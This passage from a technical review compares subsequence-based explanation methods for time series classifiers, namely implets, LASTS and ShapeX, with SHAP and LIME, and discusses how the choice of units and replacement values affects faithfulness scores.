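where wᵢ is the attribution of point i and λ is 0.1. The program finds a point with a high attribution, extends the stretch to the end point that gives the highest score, and then continues its search after that point. An implet must contain at least three points and at most half the series.

As printed, the formula would always select the longest permitted stretch, because both terms grow with every added point. Yet on one dataset the implets were typically three points long, so the program probably works differently. The method makes sense if the attributions keep their signs and are measured relative to their average, so that unimportant points are negative. With attributions of 1.2, 0.8, −0.05, 0.9 and −0.6, the running score would be 1.3, 2.2, 2.25, 3.25 and 2.75. The implet would end at the fourth point, where the score peaks, and would include the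 third despite its slightly negative attribution.

An implet comes from an attribution, so it inherits the attribution's errors. Meng and colleagues state that their method assumes the attribution reflects the model's behaviour.

They tested implets on 13 two-class datasets with two convolutional networks, a simple one and the deeper InceptionTime. They replaced each implet with a smooth random curve and compared the fall in accuracy with the fall after replacing a random stretch of the same length. Replacing implets almost always lowered accuracy more. They ran the same test on shapelets, which the shapelet transform selects from the data. Replacing these often lowered accuracy substantially, but usually by no more than replacing random stretches did, and sometimes by less.

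This is good evidence that the discriminative stretches of a dataset are often not the ones that matter most to a particular network, but weaker evidence about how implets compare with saliency maps or SHAP. Implets worked best when they came from saliency maps or two other gradient-based methods, and worst when they came from LIME or the standard version of SHAP. Meng and colleagues explain that LIME and SHAP gave high scores to a few scattered points, which made it hard to form stretches. Those points might still have been the ones that mattered most to the network. Checking this would require replacing the same number of high-scoring points without grouping them, which the experiment didn't do.

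Implets did poorly on three datasets. In one, each series gives one day's hourly pedestrian counts in Melbourne's Chinatown, and the task is to tell weekdays from weekends. Replacing three hours with a smooth curve changed little, but implets did much better when Meng and colleagues used the series average instead. For the engine recordings in FordA, they replaced all the implets at once, which helped for InceptionTime but not for the simple network. They chose these tests after seeing the first results, so the improvement is weaker evidence than the original comparison. On FordA, Rezaei and Liu found that removing frequencies changed a network's decisions far more often than removing points in time, so subsequences may be the wrong unit for that dataset.

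Meng and colleagues also grouped similar implets from half of each dataset and averaged each group into a typical shape. They then searched the other half for the stretches most like these shapes, without using attributions, and replaced them. Accuracy fell nearly as much as when they replaced implets. The shapes therefore help predict which stretches matter in new series. In a dataset like GunPoint, though, similar movements occur at similar times, so position may account for part of the result.

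### LASTS: rules from synthetic neighbours

LASTS, which Spinnato, Guidotti and colleagues describe in *Understanding Any Time Series Classifier with a Subsequence-based Explainer* (2023), uses the model's own labels to find subsequences. It relies on an autoencoder, a network that compresses a series into a few numbers and reconstructs the series from them:

1. The program varies the compressed numbers until it finds a similar series that the classifier labels differently.
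2. It generates about 500 synthetic series close to that one and has the classifier label them.
3. It finds subsequences that distinguish the series with the original label from the others.
4. It trains a small decision tree on the presence or absence of these subsequences.

In one example, the explanation is that a series belongs to the class "bell" because it contains a certain rising pattern. Unlike a map of scores, such a rule can also show that the absence of a pattern mattered.

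On four datasets and two classifiers, the best version's trees agreed with the classifier in 98% to 100% of cases, compared with 78% to 97% for a single tree meant to imitate the classifier everywhere. But a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different features, as Rudin objected in the case of COMPAS. The autoencoder may make this more likely, because it learns to produce realistic series. If it were trained on the 1,000 lemons and limes, it might generate few or no long green fruit, and the tree could not show whether the sorter used colour or length.

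The reconstruction also removes fine detail, which Spinnato and colleagues describe as noise but which a classifier might respond to. LASTS can also fail to produce any explanation. When Meng and colleagues tried it, changing the compressed numbers rarely altered the predictions. They left LASTS out of their comparison because it found no meaningful subsequences for most datasets.

| Method | Source of the subsequences | Labels that guide the choice | Role of the explained model |
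|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeX | Curves learned from training data | The dataset's labels | Scores the finished segments |
| Implet | The series being explained | None directly | Provides the attributions that define the segments |
| LASTS | Synthetic series from an autoencoder | The model's predictions | Labels the synthetic series |

### A random explanation that nearly came first

Studies that don't propose a subsequence method have also tested LIME and SHAP. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues trained text classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words each model used. LIME's explanations recovered over 90% of them. This shows that LIME can find a model's features when there are few of them and they are the same units that LIME scores. A deep network for time series has no such short, known list of features to check LIME against.

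In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared SHAP with dCAM, which shows where a convolutional network's last layers responded most strongly in favour of a class. One dataset contained three-channel accelerometer recordings of people jumping. The other tracked eight points on the body during the military press, a weightlifting exercise. They cut each channel into ten windows for SHAP and included random scores as a check.

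| Explanation | Jumps | Military press |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, one model for all channels | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| dCAM | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| SHAP, separate model for each channel | 0.05 | not tested |
| Weights of a linear classifier | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SHAP beat dCAM on both datasets, but on the jump dataset it beat random scores by only 0.01. The best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0 on each dataset, so the scores are probably relative. If so, a score of 1.00 means only that no other method did better, not that the explanation is good.

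The scores come from AMEE, an evaluation method that Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim presented in *Robust Explainer Recommendation for Time Series Classification* (2023). AMEE replaces the parts of each series that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far accuracy falls on several separate classifiers, called referees, rather than on the model being explained. It also uses several kinds of replacement, here averages and random noise, so that the result doesn't depend on a single one.

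Like ROAR, AMEE is better at finding the informative parts of a dataset than at testing faithfulness, because the referees may use different features from the explained model. The comparison also favoured SHAP, because SHAP explained the classifier ROCKET, which was also one of the three referees. dCAM explained a deep network, and none of the referees was a deep network.

Serramazza and colleagues suggest that random scores did so well because the jump recordings contain long quiet parts after the landing. The difference in units may also have contributed, because replacing SHAP's top windows leaves the other windows intact, whereas replacing random points can disturb the whole recording. But the difference in units can't be the full explanation, since random scores did badly on the military press.

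### Changing the windows and the replacement values

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways to cut a series into segments for SHAP, using five datasets and four classifiers. Seven of the methods cut where the signal changes, and the eighth uses windows of equal length. Equal windows did as well as the other methods or better in most cases, and they conclude that the number of segments matters more than how the segments are chosen. One might expect the position of the cuts to matter if shapelets were better units than arbitrary windows, but none of the eight methods used shapelets, so the study does not rule out an advantage for ShapeX's segments.

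The exceptions depended on how the explanations were tested. For one network trained on the brightness of stars, three of the methods did worse than the others when the test replaced points with random noise, but better when it replaced them with an average. For a classifier trained on GunPoint, whether SHAP did better filling hidden windows with zeros or with the average training series depended on which of two measures was used.

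They also found that dividing a segment's score by its length usually improved the results when segments differed in length. Suppose a 30-point segment scores 0.6 and a 5-point segment scores 0.3. If every point receives its segment's full score, the test removes the long segment first. If the scores are divided by length, each point in the long segment gets 0.02 and each point in the short segment gets 0.06, so the test removes the short segment first, even though the classifier and the Shapley values are the same. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026) reports that the same explanation method can also give substantially different results in different software packages.

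Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026), in *MotionBench-XAI*, varied the units and the replacement values together. The units were windows of time, spatial parts such as a body joint, or one joint during one window. The replacements were zeros, averages, values copied from other sequences, or values that a generative model predicted from the visible parts. For synthetic data, Papillon and colleagues could compute the exact Shapley values, and they defined each method's error as 1 minus the correlation between its estimates and those values.

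In simulated walking, the error with one generative model was 0.87 for windows but only 0.22 for joints. Walking is so regular that each window can be predicted from the others, so all windows should get almost the same score, and small errors can change their ranking. But with values copied from other sequences, the error was 0.16 for both windows and joints. The effect of the unit therefore depended on the replacement in this example, although Papillon and colleagues conclude that the choice of unit matters more than the choice of replacement.

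The correct answer also depends on the replacement. On one dataset, filling gaps with zeros gave an error of 0.00 when measured against interventional Shapley values, which ignore correlations between windows, and 0.25 against observational ones, which account for them.

Nobody knows the exact Shapley values for real data, so Papillon and colleagues hid units of the input and measured how well their scores predicted the fall in the model's output. The table shows this correlation (1 is best) for three kinds of recording. The spatial units were joints for walking, leads (electrode signals) for the heart, and frequency bands for sound.

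| Replacement | Walking, windows | Walking, joints | Heart, windows | Heart, leads | Sound, windows | Sound, frequency bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Copied values | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Generative model | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Windows scored higher than spatial units in every row, although both columns in each pair come from the same model and recordings. The best replacement also depended on the unit. For sound, copied values did best with windows, and the generative model did best with frequency bands.

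A different method often did best on another measure, the average fall in the output as the highest-ranked units are removed. For the windows in the walking data, the method using averages scored 0.29 on this measure, and the one using copied values scored 0.12. Each method also used its own replacement values for the removed units, so the methods weren't tested on the same altered inputs.

### More faithful, or easier to score?

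Larger units can improve a score without improving the explanation. If an explanation treated the whole series as one segment, that segment's Shapley value would equal the fall in output when the series is removed. The explanation would correctly predict the effect of the only removal the test could make, but it would not show which part of the series mattered. The walking data had 4 windows and 17 joints, which may be one reason that windows scored higher.

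Coarse units can also score higher when explanations are tested against regions marked by annotators. Suppose annotators mark a 20-point pattern, but the classifier responds only to the three points at its peak. A faithful explanation would highlight only those three points, while a segment covering the pattern would highlight all 20 and get a higher score. On the heart recordings, ShapeX's score for covering the marked points rose from 0.38 with match scores alone to 0.70 with full segments, but its area under the precision-recall curve rose by only about 0.03.

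Serramazza and colleagues saw this effect in tests on synthetic data. Averaging dCAM's scores over blocks of ten points slightly improved every measure, although it added no information about the network. They had also designed the data so that each of SHAP's segments contained either only informative points or only uninformative ones, which can't be arranged in real series.

Some of the benefit of subsequences is real. Testing the whole ten-point dip finds something the classifier uses that testing single points misses. Segment boundaries that match the edges of the dip also help. If two ten-point windows each contained half of the dip, each would get half the credit and extend it to five points that had no effect.

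The strongest evidence of greater faithfulness comes from Meng and colleagues' comparison of implets with the shapelet transform. Relative to replacing random stretches of the same length, replacing implets did more damage than replacing shapelets. Both methods produced subsequences, so the use of coarser units can't explain the difference. It's probably because the implets came from the model's own attributions. For ShapeX, the evidence that shapelets make better segments than equal windows is limited to two datasets and a test that counted correct labels.

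A fairer comparison would explain one classifier with ShapeX's segments, implets, equal windows and ungrouped SHAP scores. It would replace the same number of points in the same way each time and measure the change in the classifier's own output. There is good reason to think subsequences are easier to read than scattered points, but until someone runs such a test, the evidence that they are more faithful than SHAP comes mainly from tests that didn't include this comparison.
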